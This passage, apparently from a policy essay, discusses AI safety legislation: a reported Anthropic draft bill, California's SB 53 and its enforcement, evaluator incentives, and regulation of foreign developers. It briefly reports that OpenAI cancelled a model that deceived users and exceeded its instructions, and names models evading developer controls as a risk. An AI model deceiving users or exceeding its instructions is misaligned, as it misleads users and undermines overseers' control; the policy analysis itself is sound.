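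Anthropic has pitched its own draft bill to members of Congress, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results.

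The word "imminent" sets a high bar. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived users and exceeded its instructions, but officials would probably have struggled to show that this behavior put more than 50 people in imminent danger. A law with that threshold could stop an extreme release without changing most decisions about flagged models. The pay rule removes one temptation for evaluators, but another remains if developers can choose which evaluator to hire next time.

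By mid-November Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported one, according to Barmann.

### Objections to enforcement

A law that enforces a company's own rules can encourage companies to write vague ones. OpenAI's promise to rate four kinds of risk gave the Midas Project its clearest complaint, and a competitor's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to promise no ratings. Legislators could set minimum contents for a framework, so that every large developer had to publish ratings for the same risks. They could also have courts read an ambiguous rule against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. Under that reading, OpenAI would have had to apply the disputed safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex or revise its rule before the launch.

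Legal thresholds may also cover the wrong companies. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CCIA objects that small developers can build models with similar abilities. California's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but the legislature has to adopt them. A threshold based on what a model can do would be more accurate if officials had tests they trusted.

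The lack of trusted tests is the main argument against giving officials more power now. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* favours disclosure over approval before release, because researchers have not agreed on standards for dangerous behaviour and lawmakers need the information first. AEI likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument against writing today's benchmarks into law. But it depends on the disclosure rules capturing the important information, and SB 53's incident rules missed the most serious break-in of their first year.

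Regulators may also lack the staff and knowledge to judge a frontier model. Ziosi accepts that California needs stronger ways to evaluate models and gather information about incidents. A regulator with these limits can still check whether a company published a rating, kept a dated record or answered a subpoena, but it would need independent experts before overruling a developer on how dangerous a model is.

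Enforcement is hardest against developers abroad. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the large American developers want European and Californian customers. But a foreign company with no assets in a jurisdiction has little reason to pay fines imposed there, and anyone can copy a model once its developer publishes the weights. Wiener told Mission Local that countless open-source models were already available, many of them developed overseas. Rules that bind only domestic developers would still make those developers' releases safer, but they could also increase what a foreign rival gains from going ahead with a release.

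### Releases changed so far

There is no clear public case of a developer delaying, restricting or cancelling a model because of SB 53. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra while the law was in force, and the Midas Project thought each release broke it. The law's visible effects are on documents, such as the separate compliance frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a possible exception, but its poor test results are a better explanation than the law for why OpenAI cancelled that particular model. The cancellation came two weeks after the Midas Project's September complaint and after Bonta had opened his investigation, and OpenAI's lawyers may well have advised caution. But SB 53 did not forbid the release, and OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra despite the complaint about it. OpenAI also cancelled the newer model everywhere, not just in California.

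New York's act has not yet taken effect, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August. European privacy law provides an older and clearer example. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard after the Irish data protection regulator said it had not seen the company's assessment of the privacy risks. Google launched Bard there about a month later, with changes to its privacy controls. Google wrote the assessment itself, but the company had to satisfy a regulator that could restrict the product. Privacy rules were much more settled than tests for dangerous AI abilities, so the regulator could ask for a specific document and did not have to prove that Bard was unsafe.
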